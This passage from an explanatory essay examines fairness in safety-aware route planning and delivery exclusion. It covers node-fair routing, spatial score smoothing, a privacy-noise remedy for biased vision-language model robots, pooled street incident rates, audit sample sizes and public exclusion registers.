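
Adding fairness to an ordinary route planner can also make its routes less fair. Standard search methods need a penalty that they can add up street by street, but the mix of people along a route depends on the whole route. Suppose a city is half young and half old, and a route passes through one all-young area and one all-old area. The route matches the city perfectly, yet each area on its own is as unbalanced as possible, so a planner that adds up the imbalance of each area will avoid both. When Brandão and colleagues tried this shortcut, unfairness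 doubled. They warn that it could make a robot avoid minority areas because those areas differ from the city's average, which would reproduce the exclusion the rule was meant to prevent.

In *Fair navigation planning*, a workshop paper on the same project, Brandão (2020) points out that a planner needs demographic data to be fair to groups, and that collecting it creates privacy risks. Without this data, a designer can still be fair to locations.

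Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis, describes a way to do this for ordinary route planners, called node fairness. A planner that always recommends the shortest route sends everyone past the same shops. The alternative uses "forward paths", on which every intersection is nearer to the destination than the one before, and picks among them at random. It sets the probabilities in stages:

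1. Find the highest chance of a visit that the planner can guarantee to every intersection on any forward path.
2. Fix the chance for intersections that cannot do better.
3. Repeat for the others until none is left.

In the final result, no intersection could get more visitors unless another that was no better off got fewer. Some still get far more visitors than others because they are better located, and Ferrara regards that as a fair reward.

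The tests covered seven real road networks, with 100 pairs of starting points and destinations in each. The table compares the method with a standard algorithm that lists several of the shortest routes. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and it is 0 when every intersection is equally likely to be visited and approaches 1 when a few intersections get nearly all the visits. In Florida, the seventh network, the standard algorithm was too slow to finish.

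| Road network | Inequality, shortest routes | Inequality, node-fair routes | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 0.29 | 0.18 | 4.0% |
| Piedmont, California | 0.34 | 0.20 | 4.1% |
| Buenos Aires | 0.62 | 0.39 | 5.5% |
| Eastern US | 0.51 | 0.37 | 6.0% |
| Essaouira, Morocco | 0.48 | 0.27 | 6.6% |
| Kyoto | 0.66 | 0.40 | 8.3% |

These detours are modest for a large drop in inequality, though the results come from computed routes that nobody traveled. The method also doesn't guarantee a maximum length or account for danger, so it would send some walkers through the unlit underpass. A designer could first include hazards in each route's score, then spread users randomly over the routes that score close to the best. That would also prevent a small change in a weight from moving every user off a street at once. But some users would get a longer route than others who made the same request.

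Shaham and colleagues take another approach to fairness between locations. Their rule says that nearby places must get similar scores:

|score of place 1 − score of place 2| ≤ c × distance between them

Scores run from 0 to 1. In the version that judges places by their distance from a reference point, distances are scaled so that the largest is 1. The rule limits the difference between two places' scores to c times how far apart they are. Suppose two houses are 0.05 apart and have scores of 0.8 and 0.3. Their scores differ by 0.5, but the rule allows a difference of at most 0.05 when c = 1 and 0.2 when c = 4. The researchers enforce the rule by fitting a smooth curve to the scores a model has produced, so scores change gradually at a district's edge.

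The researchers tested the smoothing offline on past data. A model that judged whether New York taxi fares were fair broke the rule for 32% of pairs of trips. With c = 1, smoothing removed every violation but moved the scores farthest from the model's original predictions. For Chicago, the researchers scored the cells of a fine grid by predicted crime, as a basis for dividing a police budget. At first, 44% of the comparisons broke the rule, and smoothing at looser settings brought that below 30%.

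Requiring nearby places to have similar safety scores would end the arbitrary difference between neighbors on either side of a "high-risk" line. But it conflicts with penalizing specific hazards instead of whole districts. If a dangerous underpass is next to a well-lit, safe street, the rule makes the underpass look safer than it is and the street look more dangerous. The rule therefore suits insurance premiums or budgets, where abrupt jumps between neighboring areas cause the harm, better than walking directions, where the user needs to know about that particular underpass.

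### Can a robot be fairer if it knows less?

*Fairness risk and its privacy-enabled solution in AI-driven robotic applications* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a remedy for bias in robots that use vision-language models to choose where to go. The researchers asked three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1, which of two human resources staff should receive a confidential document about leave. Tom was 25 and Asian, Mary was 55 and American, and their offices were equally far away. Over 100 runs, the models consistently chose Mary, who would have ended up with all the work.

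The remedy is to randomly change some personal details before the model reads them. For example, the filter might pass on Tom's real name with a probability of 70% and otherwise replace it with Mary's. It does the same with age and race. In tests of all three models, the work became more evenly divided as the filter replaced details more often.

The method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what an output can reveal about a person. If the burden of a task does not itself depend on the personal details, and those details are statistically independent of everything else the model knows, then:

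log (one person's expected burden ÷ the other's) ≤ ε

Here ε measures how much the corrupted details still reveal. For one detail that is right 70% of the time, ε is log (0.7 ÷ 0.3), so one person's burden can be at most 2.3 times the other's. But Tom and Mary differ in three details. If the filter corrupts each one separately, the limits multiply, and one person's burden can be up to (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 13, times the other's. Guaranteeing a ratio below 2 would require each detail to be wrong about 45% of the time.

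A filter that corrupts sensitive data works better for personal attributes than for places. Delivery software doesn't need a customer's age or race, so corrupting them doesn't affect deliveries. But it does need the address, and if the filter changes that, the parcel goes to the wrong house. In a segregated city, the address also carries information about race, which breaks the assumption that the two are independent. Removing neighborhood names from a language model's prompt fails for a related reason, because it removes the warning about real danger along with the prejudice.

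Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to other information, such as the type of document, did not reliably help. In one mathematical example, two groups received equal amounts without the noise, but with it one group received four times as much as the other. They ran the navigation tests on scanned maps of building interiors and describe no trial with a physical robot. All three models date from 2024.

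### Estimating danger from a handful of trips

None of these rules works if the risk figures are wrong, and most streets have too few incidents for a reliable rate of their own. A planner that assumes the worst about such streets will avoid them because it knows little about them. Pooling is a milder solution. It combines a street's own record with the average for similar streets:

rate = (incidents + k × average rate) ÷ (trips + k)

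The number k sets how much weight the average gets, measured in trips. It should be larger when similar streets differ less in their actual incident rates. If the average is 20 incidents per million walks and k is 200,000, every street starts with the equivalent of 4 incidents in 200,000 walks.

| Street | Walks | Incidents | Own rate per million | Pooled rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, no incidents | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 19.5 |
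| Quiet street, one incident | 5,000 | 1 | 200 | 24.4 |
| Busy street, many incidents | 500,000 | 40 | 80 | 62.9 |

With a limit of 50 per million, a planner that used each street's own rate would avoid the quiet street after one robbery. A planner that used pooled rates would still allow the quiet street but avoid the busy one, where 40 incidents are strong evidence of danger.

If the designer groups "similar" streets by district, the planner goes back to rating every street in a poor district by the district's average. Lighting, width, traffic and the number of people about are better grounds for comparison. The designer also needs to apply the discount described for patrol data to incidents that officers found because a forecast had sent them there, or the average will be too high.

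Pooled rates respond slowly to change. If a gang starts robbing people on the quiet street on Monday, the pooled rate will have barely moved by Friday, and people will be exposed to robbery that week because the planner gives little weight to small numbers of incidents. The dated hazard warnings are needed for this period. A few attacks in one week can justify a two-week warning, even if they are weak evidence of the street's long-term rate.

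More data would help, but collecting it can put people at risk. Streets with rates of 20 and 80 incidents per million walks would produce, on average, 1 and 4 incidents in 50,000 walks, a difference that is hard to tell from chance. In 200,000 walks they would produce 4 and 16, a fairly clear difference. A company should not get those walks by quietly sending users down a street it suspects is dangerous. It can learn from people who go there anyway, pay for a survey of victims or send staff to inspect the street in daylight. A delivery company that has left a district could reopen it with a few well-paid volunteers working in pairs, though their results would only show how safe the district is for pairs.

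### Audits, public reasons and appeals

With these repairs, the whole objective is:

minimize, over all trips: travel time + Σ (pooled probability × severity of each current hazard) + loss to the places avoided

subject to: service in every zone ≥ the floor, and risk to every worker ≤ the limit

A correct formula can still produce unfair results if the data is bad or somebody sets the numbers carelessly, so outsiders need a way to test what the system actually does. Comparing rich and poor districts directly proves little, because their risks may differ. An auditor can instead match neighborhoods with similar risk but different residents, as Nguyen and Lin did for language models, and compare waiting times, detours or refusals within each pair:

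gap = average over pairs of (wait in the neighborhood with more minority residents − wait in its match)

The number of pairs limits what the audit can find. As a rule of thumb, the smallest gap it will reliably detect is about 2.8 × s ÷ √n, where n is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 4 minutes, an audit using the 28 pairs that Nguyen and Lin found in Los Angeles would reliably detect a gap of about 2.1 minutes or more. With their eight pairs in Chicago, the gap would have to be about 4 minutes, so an audit there could easily miss an unfair delay of 3 minutes. Passing a small audit therefore does not show that a company is fair. Ferrara likewise argues that in fairness audits generally, fixed thresholds raise false alarms when groups are small, while a test that accounts for sample size shows when the data cannot settle the question.

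Equal averages can also hide unequal treatment. A route planner might add a penalty to Black neighborhoods for crime and subtract an equal one for light traffic, so that the two cancel out. Ferrara's thesis proposes training a second model to predict people's group from the explanations of the first model's decisions. If its predictions are better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently. For safety judgments, the auditor would also have to run this test on similarly dangerous neighborhoods, because real differences in danger would show up in the explanations.

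If the auditor matches neighborhoods on recorded crime, and police record a larger share of the crime in Hispanic neighborhoods, the auditor will pair each Hispanic neighborhood with one that is actually more dangerous. Equal service would then look fair even though the Hispanic neighborhood deserved better. Matching on homicides or victim surveys is more reliable, but homicides are rare and surveys seldom cover single neighborhoods.

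An audit finds patterns, while a resident usually wants to know about one decision. For that, a company could keep a public register of every place it excludes. An invented entry might read:

- **Place and hours:** Mill Lane underpass, 8 p.m. to 6 a.m.
- **Reason:** 3 attacks on couriers in 6,000 trips since September 1.
- **Tried first:** couriers in pairs, for four weeks.
- **Review date:** December 15. The exclusion ends that day unless the company renews it with new evidence.
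- **Appeals:** to a safety officer outside the delivery team, who answers within 14 days.

The entry gives the number of trips as well as attacks, so readers can calculate the rate of attacks, which they could not do from Amazon's statement about Washington. The company should keep entries after an exclusion ends, whereas Domino's stores could discard their records after three months. A resident could appeal by showing that the city had repaired the lights, or that another carrier had been using the underpass without trouble. The absence of attacks on the company's own couriers since September would not show that the underpass was safe, because they had stopped going there.

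Publishing the register could give the listed places a bad reputation, and buyers or insurers might use it against residents who never had a parcel stolen. It could also show robbers which streets couriers still use. Naming one underpass and the hours affected does less damage than naming a district, and a company could give sensitive details only to the affected residents and a regulator. But secrecy can also prevent residents from challenging an exclusion. According to the city's lawsuit, Amazon never told Prime members in the two Washington ZIP codes that they had been excluded.

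Appeals also favor people with the time and confidence to make them. Residents of a wealthy, well-organized street could use the same procedure to have it declared hazardous to through traffic, and the cars would move to a street whose residents had not complained. Whoever decides an appeal therefore needs to find out where the diverted traffic would go, and hear from the people who live there, before changing the map.
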